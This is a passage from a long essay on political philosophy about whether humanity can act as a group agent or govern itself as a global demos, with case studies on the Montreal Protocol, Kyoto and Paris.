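| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The court rejects each of the two grounds for a retrial by two votes to one, but also decides by two votes to one that there must be a retrial. Its findings are therefore inconsistent, even though each judge's own views are consistent.

This is the discursive dilemma. In a 2002 paper, List and Pettit proved that it is not limited to majority voting (Sugden 2012, *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*). Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of views from the members, gives every member equal weight, and settles every question in the same way, based only on the votes on that question. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete and consistent.

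A group therefore has to give something up. If the judges voted only on the two grounds and deduced the answer, they would refuse the retrial, although two of the three think the appellant should have one. The court would then have a view of its own that most of its members reject. This procedure also rewards dishonesty. Judge A could get the retrial by pretending to think the confession was forced, since A and B would then outvote C on that ground. Some critics conclude that a group's supposed beliefs are often only the result of its members' tactics.

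A world referendum could run into the same problem. Suppose a third of humanity wants to keep global warming below two degrees, thinks this requires closing every coal plant by 2040, and so wants to close them. Another third wants the same limit but thinks the plants can stay open if they capture their carbon. The last third agrees that the limit would mean closing the plants, but rejects the limit. Two thirds then support the limit, two thirds believe it requires closing the plants, and two thirds vote to keep them open. Holding the referendum again would not help unless people changed their minds. Humanity would need a body that could notice the contradiction and had the authority to resolve it, and it has none.

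### Acting together without a constitution

Other theories put less weight on formal organization. Margaret Gilbert holds that people become a "plural subject" when they jointly commit to doing something as a body. If two people agree to go for a walk together, neither can cancel the agreement alone, and each can complain if the other wanders off. To make such a commitment, people must openly express their readiness to one another. Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), finds it implausible that the world's population has this kind of readiness, even though he believes humanity can have duties. He seems to be right, since most people have never told the rest of the world that they are ready to act with it.

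In Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention, people can act together without forming a group agent. Two people paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, they fit their plans together so that one doesn't paint red over the other's blue, each responds to what the other does, and both know all this. Humanity doesn't meet the first condition, because there is nothing that everyone intends humanity to do. Schwenkenbecher, who has a similar view of joint action, imagines five million people who cut their carbon emissions. They act jointly if they do it as members of a campaign, each expecting the others to do their share, but not if each does it privately because it seems right, even if the total reduction is the same.

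In *Abilities and Obligations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins adopts Carol Rovane's account, on which a group is an agent if there is a commitment to rational unity, meaning a commitment to making its beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears fit together. The group need not have succeeded yet. Humanity subsidises both coal and solar power, but that alone does not disqualify it, since many governments do the same. Humanity is not an agent on this account because there is no commitment to resolving such contradictions across the whole species.

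In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) requires much less. Someone must set compatible goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two people must let these guide their own decisions, and someone must assign the roles. A founder and one volunteer could meet these conditions. But the resulting agent would include only the people who took part, so a charity that works for humanity would not make humanity an agent.

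### What humanity can do anyway

Collins argues that a group can have abilities without being an agent. She calls such groups non-agentive, and her examples include humanity and all carbon emitters. On her definition, a non-agentive group is able to produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it.

Humanity, for example, can make Earth uninhabitable. People could do it by flying, burning fuel and clearing forests, without wanting the result or knowing they were contributing to it. If one person could no longer afford to fly but another became able to cut down trees, humanity would still have the ability. The ability doesn't depend on exactly who can do what, and Collins takes this as one reason to attribute it to the group. Another is that the contributions depend on each other, as when a passenger can fly only because other people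 sell tickets.

Her third reason is that group abilities help to explain what happens. She imagines a path through a forest. The plants may have grown that way, or thousands of people may have worn it over the years without any plan. No walker could have made it alone, but we still want to know whether people or nature made it.

Humanity can also get everyone who is able to touch their nose to do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. This sounds absurd only because people have no reason to do it. If aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless everyone touched their nose, nobody would doubt that people could comply. Collins thinks counting unused abilities is politically important, because otherwise people could claim to be unable when they are merely unwilling. Whether an unused ability amounts to control is a separate question.

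The word "robustly" rules out flukes. Fifty philosophers at a conference can all throw darts at a board, but they cannot reliably all hit the bull's eye. Even if each hit it nine times out of ten, all fifty would succeed only about once in 200 attempts.

Robustness also depends on how precisely the outcome is described. Collins says that in early 1989 no group was able to bring about the fall of the Berlin Wall on 9 November, because that date is too specific, but that some group probably was able to bring about its fall. She adds that abilities come in degrees. East Germans were more able to bring down the Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if their efforts would have succeeded in a wider range of circumstances. By the same reasoning, humanity might be able to give its trajectory a broad direction, such as away from fossil fuels, but not to produce any particular version of the twenty-second century.

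However, the definition is very broad. Suppose two journalists each know a scandalous fact, and the government would fall if they published both facts. Collins accepts that humanity is then able to bring down the government, since everyone else only has to avoid interfering. It seems to follow that humanity is able to do almost anything that one powerful person can do, so an ability of humanity may be a power that only a few people hold.

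### Why humanity cannot decide

Collins believes humanity is probably able to alleviate global warming but cannot decide to do it. She considers three ways a group with no commitment to rational unity might seem to make a decision.

Collins argues that if every person on Earth resolved to halt climate change, there would be billions of decisions rather than one decision by humanity, because each person would have the final say only over their own. A majority could not decide for humanity either, unless humanity already had a rule that the majority decides.

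People might also persuade one another, for instance on an internet forum, but each person still makes up their own mind, including anyone who promises to do whatever the others do.

The hardest case involves conditional promises. One friend says, "I'll go for a walk if you will," and the other answers, "Then I will." The philosopher David Velleman argues that the two statements together settle what both friends do. Collins compares this to a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does, which hardly makes the turn a joint decision. She grants that the friends, unlike the drivers, speak openly and in reply to each other, but she sees their exchange as a chain of causes, not one decision. This is the least convincing part of her argument, because the friends do seem to have decided something together. That matters little for humanity, though, because eight billion people have not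 exchanged such promises.

Collins concludes that humanity has no obligations. Obligations exist to guide decisions, so people make demands of adults, companies and states but not of infants or volcanoes. If God or aliens told everyone through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change, she argues, each listener would feel that they were being asked to do more than they could. The order to touch noses would work much better, because each person would know what to do. An organization turns a group's aim into instructions for its members, and humanity has none that does this for its largest problems.

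### Can a duty fall on everyone?

Wringe thinks that humanity can have duties without being an agent. If everyone has a right to enough food, someone must have a duty to provide it, and he proposes that humanity has this duty if no one else does. He thinks that one party can have a duty while another has to act on it. Young children at a theatre ought not to make a lot of noise, but their parents must keep them quiet. Similarly, one might think that the German people had a duty in 1945 to put Nazi leaders on trial, although they had no working state. Individual Germans could not hold trials, but they could help to build a state with courts. On this view, humanity's duties give individuals a duty to organize.

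Schwenkenbecher objects that nobody can have a duty for someone else to do something. The parents have a duty to teach and restrain their children, which is different from a duty to be quiet. She accepts that people can hold a duty jointly without forming an agent, as when five passers-by can save an injured driver only by working together. But she denies that all humans together can hold such a duty, because they cannot form a joint goal and contribute to it. She admits that this point is empirical, not conceptual.

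Lawford-Smith relies on the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. For example, a student whose flatmate has locked her in the bathroom has no duty to attend a protest. The student can at least try to attend, but it is hard to say what it would mean for humanity to try to do something.

In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe answers with the case of a sinking boat. The crew can get it to land if the passengers who can swim jump out and swim to the nearby shore, but the passengers have no time to organize. If the swimmers stay on board and the others drown, the swimmers can't excuse themselves by saying that they were not a collective agent. Wringe also rejects the suggestion that a group can do only what its members believe they can do together, because then anyone could reduce everybody's duties by spreading pessimism.

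The boat example shows that people can act without any structure, but every swimmer in it can see what to do. With climate change, by contrast, Lawford-Smith points out that people acting on their own initiative would choose roles very different from those a good plan would give them.

The two sides largely agree that individuals should help form groups that can act, but they disagree more deeply about what was possible. Lawford-Smith accepts that if no agent had control over an outcome, we may lament the suffering it caused but may not call it "avoidable". It is hard to believe that a famine was unavoidable if governments could have ended it by sharing their grain. Collins's view describes such cases better, because people can have the joint ability to prevent a disaster even when no one is in a position to decide that they will use it.

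### A mathematical test

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) judge whether a group is an agent by whether treating it as one predicts what it does, not by what goes on inside it. They compare a detailed model, which contains every member with their own goals, to a simple one, in which a single agent does whatever best serves one goal. A translation rule turns changes in the detailed model, such as a tax that makes citizens less keen to pollute, into changes in the simple one. The group passes the test if the two models give matching results both when nothing changes and after every change the rule covers.

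Jørgensen and colleagues also define a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must depend on its circumstances. This excludes things like a rock, which one could describe as an agent that is indifferent to everything and therefore always gets what it wants.

They tried an approximate version of the test on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens disagreed about how much their country should pollute, and each country chose its pollution level by one of three procedures. In the first, citizens reported their preferences, payments gave them a reason to be honest, and the country chose the level with the greatest total benefit. In the second, the country followed the median vote, and in the third, a randomly chosen citizen decided. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels.

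| Procedure | Error if each country is one agent | Error if nothing changes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The same citizens behaved much like a single agent under two of the procedures but not under the third, so how they made decisions mattered. The first result partly follows from the setup, because the citizens' preferences add up to exactly the kind of goal the simple model assumes, so the median vote is better evidence.

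The simulation treats countries as agents, but not the world. A simplified version shows the result of applying the test to the world. Suppose each of five countries gains *q* − *q*² from its own pollution *q* and loses 0.2*Q*² from the world's total pollution *Q*. If each does what is best for itself, given what the others do, each pollutes 0.25 and ends up 0.125 worse off than if nobody had polluted. An agent that cared equally about all five would choose a third as much pollution, which would leave each country about 0.04 better off than if nobody had polluted.

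The world in this example can pass the test even though it is not an agent that pursues the common good. The five countries together do exactly what a single agent would do if it added up all their gains and counted the damage to only one of them. This match holds even if some countries come to value their own pollution more or less. The test would therefore count this world as an agent with a goal that no country has. Jørgensen and colleagues say that they do not claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency. That limit matters here because being able to predict humanity's behaviour as if it had an aim would not put any human in control.

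A group whose members share an aim can also fail the test. In another of their examples, two players each receive 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there, whereas a single agent would pick option 1 for both. Even if all humans wanted the same future, they could get stuck in the same way. For humanity to pass the test in general, one goal would have to predict how everyone's combined behaviour would change after a new invention, a war or a famine.

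### The United Nations and the state system

The United Nations has much of the structure that humanity lacks, including voting rules, officials and a budget, and it may well be an agent. But its members are states, so India and Tuvalu have one vote each in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

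The veto offers some protection against the discursive dilemma. If a body adopts only judgments that all five members accept, it can't contradict itself unless one of them does. But it often reaches no judgment at all.

States are agents too, but a system of agents need not itself be an agent. Wringe points out that in 2017 Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, the leaders of Britain's two main parties, could together bring about a close general election. That didn't make them a single agent, and rival states that produce an arms race aren't one either. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) observe in *Can there be a global demos?* that when states provide something that benefits the whole world, the result often reflects their bargaining power. They nevertheless think the world's population could in principle become a people capable of governing itself.

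Wringe says a world state or a worldwide federation might supply the structure, but that it would be hard to argue that anything like this exists now. States have come closer on narrow questions. Every member of the United Nations belongs to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the result binds even those who voted against it.

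### Does control require an agent?

The conceptual version of the objection requires that humanity be incapable of agency, but these theories show only that it is not an agent today. The world's left-handed people are not an agent either, but they could become one by founding an association and writing a constitution. Wringe notes that a group doesn't have to be an agent already to become one, because individuals create the group agent. Otherwise, no company could ever have been formed. Organizing eight billion people would be vastly harder, but that practical obstacle supports the historical version of the objection, not the conceptual one.

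Control doesn't always require a group agent. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs control where it goes without forming a third agent. They share a goal, watch each other, and correct their course when a corner hits the wall. Humanity might likewise be able to block a danger that everyone recognises, provided people can see what they each need to do. Choosing between directions is harder because people want different futures. Some procedure has to settle which goal to pursue, and the discursive dilemma shows that counting votes may not settle it.

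Even if humanity became an agent, people might not control where it went. When the judges vote only on the grounds for a retrial, they refuse one that most of them favour. Schwenkenbecher also observes that individuals usually have little say in what their state or company does. A world government could effectively steer civilization towards a future that most people oppose.

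## Could the world's population govern itself as one people?

A dictator with a loyal army and civil service could give the world the structure it lacks. The resulting world state would be an agent, and it might even steer civilization well. But humanity would not be governing itself, just as inmates don't govern themselves in a well-run prison. Self-government also requires that people have a share in making the decisions they live under.

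Political theorists use the word "demos" for a people that can govern itself democratically. Many doubt that the world's population is a demos. If they are right, a world government could only consist of some people ruling the rest.

### Who belongs to a demos and what it must be able to do

List and Koenig-Archibugi distinguish between who belongs to a demos and what its members must be able to do together.

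One view is that the demos, the group entitled to make a decision, should include everyone the decision affects. Edward I of England used this principle in 1295, when he summoned bishops and abbots to parliament because what touches all should be approved by all. Climate policy affects everyone, so on this view its demos is global. The rival view is that a demos consists of people with a shared identity, usually a nation. A vote can't settle who belongs to the demos because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* points out, someone must first decide who may vote.

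Most of the people who will be affected by humanity's trajectory have not been born, so even in a perfectly democratic world, one generation would be deciding for those that follow.

List and Koenig-Archibugi lean towards including everyone on global issues, but they point out that neither rule of membership guarantees a group that can decide anything. They therefore define a demos as a group that fits a suitable rule of membership and could be organized democratically to act as a state does. Its members must be able to reach such an arrangement from their actual circumstances and make it work, even if they don't have a state yet. Europeans have come closer to meeting this condition over the past century, while Yugoslavs moved further from it as their country broke up.

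### Coherent and cohesive preferences

To govern itself, a group needs preferences consistent enough to guide a decision. List and Koenig-Archibugi imagine the world's population split into three equal groups over who should cut greenhouse gas emissions.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All countries | Rich countries only | No countries |
| B | Rich countries only | No countries | All countries |
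| C | No countries | All countries | Rich countries only |

Two thirds of people prefer cuts by all countries to cuts by rich countries only, two thirds prefer cuts by rich countries only to no cuts, and two thirds prefer no cuts to cuts by all countries. Whichever of these the world chose, a majority would prefer another.

If people ranked options at random, such cycles would be common in large groups. The chance that no option beats all the others would be about 9% with three options and nearly half with ten. But people don't rank options at random, and researchers have found few cycles in real preferences. List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no study that had looked for them across national borders.

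A demos needs cohesion as well as consistent majorities. If group B grew to 52% of humanity while A and C shrank to 24% each, the majority view would be consistent, because it would be B's view, but the world would be almost as divided as before. By cohesion, List and Koenig-Archibugi mainly mean agreement on what the dispute is about. If everyone sees climate policy as a scale from weak to strict, each person has a favourite point and likes other policies less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences then never form a cycle, and that no option can defeat the favourite of the person in the middle.

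List and Koenig-Archibugi propose measuring cohesion by the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single scale. The rankings of any two of the three groups fit a single scale, so the score is 67% when the groups are equal and 76% after B has grown. Researchers could use this score to compare the world with individual nations, but List and Koenig-Archibugi did not. For their own test case, they found no worldwide poll that explored people's views in any depth.

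### The International Criminal Court

The test case was the creation of the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. There was no poll, so each government's position was used as a substitute for its people's views, though admittedly a very imperfect one.

In the 1990s, governments divided into three camps over a proposed international criminal court. One wanted a strong court that could prosecute without permission from the UN Security Council or the countries involved. Another wanted a weak court or none, because it feared that great powers would use a court against weaker states. A third wanted the Security Council to control the court. List and Koenig-Archibugi inferred each camp's second choice from its arguments, and found that the rankings may have formed a cycle like the one over emissions.

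Yet in July 1998, 120 governments voted for a strong court, with 7 against and 21 abstentions. Its supporters had held conferences and workshops, and had made little or no use of threats or rewards. Human rights groups had given small delegations legal advice and free translations. List and Koenig-Archibugi conclude that deliberation across borders can bring a global demos closer, at least on some issues.

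This is better evidence about diplomats than about the world's population. Each state had one vote, and China, India and the United States, which together have nearly two fifths of the world's people, have never joined the court. Most of the new support came from governments that had not clearly taken a side, and these are easier to persuade than opponents. The conference chair also helped by assembling a package that included concessions to doubters.

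### Trust, language and shared identity

Democracy requires people to obey decisions they voted against. They are more willing to obey if they trust the winners to respect their rights and expect to win some other time. The political theorist David Miller therefore argues that a democracy's members need "sufficient convergence of interests and belief". A Norwegian who loses an election to other Norwegians shares many interests and beliefs with the winners, but might be much less willing to accept losing a world vote on free speech.

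The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that most people are comfortable debating politics only in their own language. In *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001) he calls national and linguistic units "the best and perhaps the only sort of forum" for real participation. He also denies that a common danger alone makes people a community. The same greenhouse gases may flood one country and dry out another, but he thinks the two peoples share a fate only if they care about each other's fate and want to share it.

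On this view, building a world democracy too early could also do harm by moving decisions from national parliaments that people understand and use to a distant one they do not.

In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini imagines a democratic world climate organization that votes that polluters must pay, and therefore orders the United States to admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She thinks the United States would almost certainly refuse.

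### Four readings of a slogan

Even so, Valentini defends global democracy as a distant ideal. She finds four different arguments in the slogan "No global demos, no global democracy".

The slogan could mean that no decision applies to everyone, which would make global democracy undesirable. Valentini replies that border controls restrict everyone's movement, and that trade rules and climate policy affect nearly everyone. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that equal votes would be unfair because these policies affect people unequally. His example is climate policy, in which someone in the Maldives has far more at stake than someone in Britain. Valentini would give people a say in proportion to their stakes. She admits that people will disagree about the size of those stakes, but thinks some comparisons are clear. Even if it is clear that Bangladeshis have more at stake than Britons,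 that doesn't settle how many more votes Bangladeshis should get.

Valentini accepts that a global democracy would not work now, because people lack the necessary trust and shared principles, but she denies that this makes the ideal pointless. When slavery was a dominant practice, nobody could have shown in detail how a society would manage without it, yet abolition was still worth pursuing.

A bolder claim is that global democracy could never work. Some say people can't feel solidarity with billions of strangers. Valentini answers that citizens of large countries are already mostly strangers to one another, and that an unemployed Spaniard may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a Spanish banker. Others say the world is too diverse, but Canada and India are diverse democracies. Still others say voters could not follow world politics, but voters already have trouble following national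 politics and rely on parties to digest information for them. Parties can work across borders too, since members of the European Parliament have long tended to vote with their party rather than their country.

Finally, the slogan could mean that the route to global democracy would involve too much harm. Valentini had not seen anyone make this argument, so she constructs it from remarks by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If a people forms only by resisting a common oppressor, the world would need a global tyrant before it could have a global demos. She replies that there are other routes. Fear of nuclear war might push countries into a common government, or existing international bodies might become more democratic one by one.

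Valentini's replies succeed partly because she asks only whether there is reason to hope for global democracy, not whether anyone can show how to reach it. That is a fair test of an ideal, but it leaves open how likely the world's population is ever to govern itself.

### Would a world democracy last?

In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi (2024) looked for evidence on what would happen if someone established a democratic world state. He defines a universal republic as a federal state that any population can join. Its citizens elect its officials, and it leaves most decisions to national and local governments. Immanuel Kant feared that a world state would become a "soulless despotism", and later critics have often relied on Kant's authority rather than on data.

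Koenig-Archibugi (2025) estimates in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think* that if the world were a single country, democracy there would be about as likely to survive as it has been, on average, in countries that were democratic at some point since 1900. He used lasso, a machine-learning method that picks out the most useful predictors from a long list, to find which economic, cultural and other features predict how long democracy survives. The data covered most of the world's countries over 120 years. He then entered the figures for the whole world as if it were one country.

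That is a useful answer to people who think tyranny would be certain, because it suggests that the world's inequality and its mix of religions and languages would not doom a democracy. But it is only partly reassuring, because that average includes Weimar Germany. Foreign armies defeated the dictatorship that followed, and there would be none to defeat a world dictatorship. The method also assumes that what holds for countries would hold for a state of eight billion people with no neighbours.

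Koenig-Archibugi rules out creating such a state by force, because nine countries have nuclear weapons. Governments would have to give up some sovereignty voluntarily, and conditions would have to be favourable around the world at the same time. He calls this unlikely but doesn't estimate the probability.

### What people tell pollsters

In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) tested whether ordinary people would reject any world government, as critics often assume. Between 2017 and 2021, they surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together have just over half of the world's population. They randomly gave people different descriptions of a world government and asked how strongly they supported or opposed it, with no neutral option. The table shows the percentage who supported each version.

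| Description of the world government | Countries weighted equally | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48 | 58 |
| Democratic | 67 | 71 |
| Deals only with global issues | 66 | 69 |
| Democratic and deals only with global issues | 69 | 72 |

The United States was the only country where no version won a majority, and 31% of the Americans in the sample gave no answer. Support tended to be higher in countries that were poorer, less free, less powerful or more populous.

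These results refute the claim that most people reject the idea outright, but much of the support is mild. With countries weighted equally, 28% "somewhat" supported a democratic government for global issues and 17% strongly supported it. China and India account for about two thirds of the population-weighted figures, but only about 2,300 of the respondents lived there. Democracy Without Borders' *Book review* of *The Universal Republic* notes that support is much lower when a question mentions giving up national independence.

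The survey also doesn't test whether people would accept being outvoted by foreigners, which Miller and Kymlicka doubt. People in a populous country may support a world government because they expect it to do what their country wants. If people in smaller countries support it for similar reasons, many of them will be disappointed.

Some evidence suggests that people would accept global policies that cost their own countries money. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) describes experiments on one such policy, a global climate scheme, in the United States and four Western European countries. Six in ten people preferred a political programme that included the scheme, and the researchers found no sign that people were overstating their support to look good. Yet politicians rarely discuss such policies.

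One reason may be that few people feel a pressing need for change. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* reports that most people in the same number of countries do not see the way the world is governed now as highly undemocratic.

### Assemblies chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly tests whether strangers from different countries can reason together, which a poll can't do. The organizers choose members by lottery, give them time to hear experts and discuss a problem, and ask for their recommendations. In 2021 a global assembly on the climate and ecological crisis brought together 100 people. Its organizers used NASA data on population density in the lottery (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

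A second global assembly, on food and climate, met online from January to March 2026, with 105 members from about 60 countries. According to Democracy Without Borders, the lottery that selected them took account of where people lived, their age and gender, and how exposed they were to global warming, with a slight preference for poorer and more vulnerable regions. *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes 14 three-hour sessions, held in groups based on time zones and with professional moderators. The Global Citizens' Assembly, which organized it, published the results as "22 Calls to Action".

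This is some evidence against Kymlicka's claim about language, because people from dozens of countries deliberated and produced a joint result. But each member had 42 hours and professional help, and there was only one member for every 78 million people on Earth. Most of humanity had not agreed to accept the result.

Nobody had to obey the assembly either. Macdonald argues in *Democratizing Global 'Bodies Politic'* that democratic rule needs both a demos to make decisions and public power, meaning institutions able to carry them out. The assembly could make recommendations, but only governments and companies could act on them.

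### A people that humanity might become

A demos in List and Koenig-Archibugi's sense may have even less control than a citizen who has never voted. The citizen has latent control because there is an election to vote in. A demos without institutions has to create them before it can exercise control, just as someone who could learn to drive has to do so before they can control a car.

Humanity could have become a demos only once people were able to reach that outcome from their actual circumstances, which rules out the Stone Age. The years after the Second World War are a more plausible starting point, since Albert Einstein, Winston Churchill and Jawaharlal Nehru all endorsed world government then. In 1945 Kwame Nkrumah, Jomo Kenyatta and other anticolonial leaders demanded independence for Black Africa, subject to what they called "inevitable world unity and federation". But most Africans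 still lived under colonial rule, and a world federation formed then would probably have left them as subjects.

Even the writers most sympathetic to a global demos do not claim that humanity has ever governed itself. List and Koenig-Archibugi doubt that the world's population could have done so in the early 1990s, even on the single question of a criminal court, and Valentini thinks global democracy would fail if tried today. These writers find nothing in the nature of humanity that rules out self-government, so their arguments count against the conceptual version of the no-control objection. But their arguments support the historical version as it applies to democratic control. If humanity has controlled anything, it has done so through agreements among governments, many of which did not answer to their own people.

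## Do treaties and bans show humanity making deliberate choices?

Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties. Most settle small matters between a few countries, such as which of two governments may tax a company that operates in both, and are too narrow to count as decisions by humanity. A few treaties and campaigns are better candidates because almost every government agreed to give up or eliminate something.

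Four tests help to show whether such an agreement was a choice by the species:

1. Nearly all states took part. A pact among a few states is a choice by those few.
2. It went against competitive incentives, so at least some states would have gained by carrying on as before if there had been no agreement. Two hundred governments that each do what already suits them have not decided anything together.
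3. It changed the outcome. Some treaties only record what states were going to do anyway.
4. It lasted for decades, long enough to affect humanity's trajectory.

The first and third tests conflict, because if every state joins a treaty, none remains outside to show what would have happened without it.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, might be destroying the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, then loses it in a second reaction and can attack another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches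 the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

The first measures against CFCs cost almost nothing. In 1978 the United States banned them in most spray cans, which could use a pump instead. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. They agreed to this before scientists established, in March 1988, that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and added more chemicals.

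Sceptics often attribute this success to substitutes that industry already had. The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested that claim by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 likely substitutes. There were few before 1987. Patents then rose by about 400% compared with those for similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, or by 135% on a second method. The rise was gradual and became clear about two years after the treaty, whereas firms hiding a finished invention would probably have patented it at once. Chemists had known of these molecules for decades, but companies still had to find out how toxic they were and how to make refrigerators work with them. Dugoua concludes that the modest target of 1987 pushed firms to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and made it easier for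 governments to agree to them.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) points out that industry also stood to gain, because the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. But he gives much of the credit for the treaty's success to a trade ban, which barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out.

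The ten countries with smoky factories show how such a ban works. Each of them lost 0.7 by cleaning up, whatever the others did. Now suppose that countries that clean up trade only with each other, the rest trade only among themselves, and each trading partner is worth 0.2.

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from cleaning up | Change in trade from joining | Total gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
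| 0 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| 6 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 7 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | −0.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

A country that joins first loses all its trading partners, but once seven others have joined, staying out is the worse choice. The difficulty is getting seven to join, and the Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Once everyone has joined, there is nobody left to punish, and Barrett notes that members never had to impose the ban. Threats to ban trade are often hard to believe because a ban also hurts the countries that impose it, but this one was credible because it also stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The real ban covered far less trade than the one in the example, so it cannot have been the only reason countries joined.

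Barrett lists other features of the treaty that helped. It required permanent cuts from poor countries as well as rich ones, though poor countries had a slower schedule. From 1990, rich countries paid poor countries' costs through a fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

The Montreal Protocol easily passes the third test. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. The campaign group EIA, in *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*, puts the phase-out of all ozone-depleting substances at 99%. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that the protocol is credited with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

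The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2022, scientists estimated that if countries kept their policies in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the UN weather agency WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The hole varies from year to year with the weather. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but this year its greatest extent was 10.5 million square miles, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The American agency NOAA (2026) attributed the greater loss to weather and said long-term recovery was still on track. Scientists have issued the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the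 end of the year.

Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Around 2012, emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 began to rise. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite research that traced an increase to China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. That correction depended on scientists detecting the gas in the air. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

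The case is weakest on the second test. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an American government estimate that the United States would have gained more than $1 trillion by cutting CFCs on its own, mostly from fewer cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. With those figures, it had good reason to cut them even without a treaty. China and India had less reason to, since most of their people had no refrigerator yet and CFCs were the cheap way to build one. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay. So the treaty went against the incentives of a large part of humanity, but not clearly against those of the United States, which pushed hardest for it.

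### Kyoto and Paris

Governments have had much less success with climate change, although they started trying at almost the same time. A 1988 conference in Toronto proposed that the world cut its carbon dioxide emissions 20% by 2005. By 2004, emissions had risen 32%. Barrett notes that Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the target at home, and none did.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits, but only for industrialised countries and only for 2008 to 2012. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts, all at once. In his view Kyoto did none of these. The United States never ratified it. China and India joined because it required no cuts from them, and Russia joined because its limit was well above its emissions. Canada's limit was 6% below its 1990 emissions, but by 2005 its emissions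 were about 30 percentage points over that limit, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving.

Kyoto's penalty for breaking the limit could not have stopped Canada. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could ask for one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or exceed its limit again. Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on steel, which the organization's judges found illegal. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

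The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. It therefore does well on the first test but hardly attempts the second. *Beyond Pledge and Review* compares the Paris review procedures with those of other agreements and concludes that the Paris procedures are unlikely to raise ambition enough on their own. The United States left the agreement on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records.

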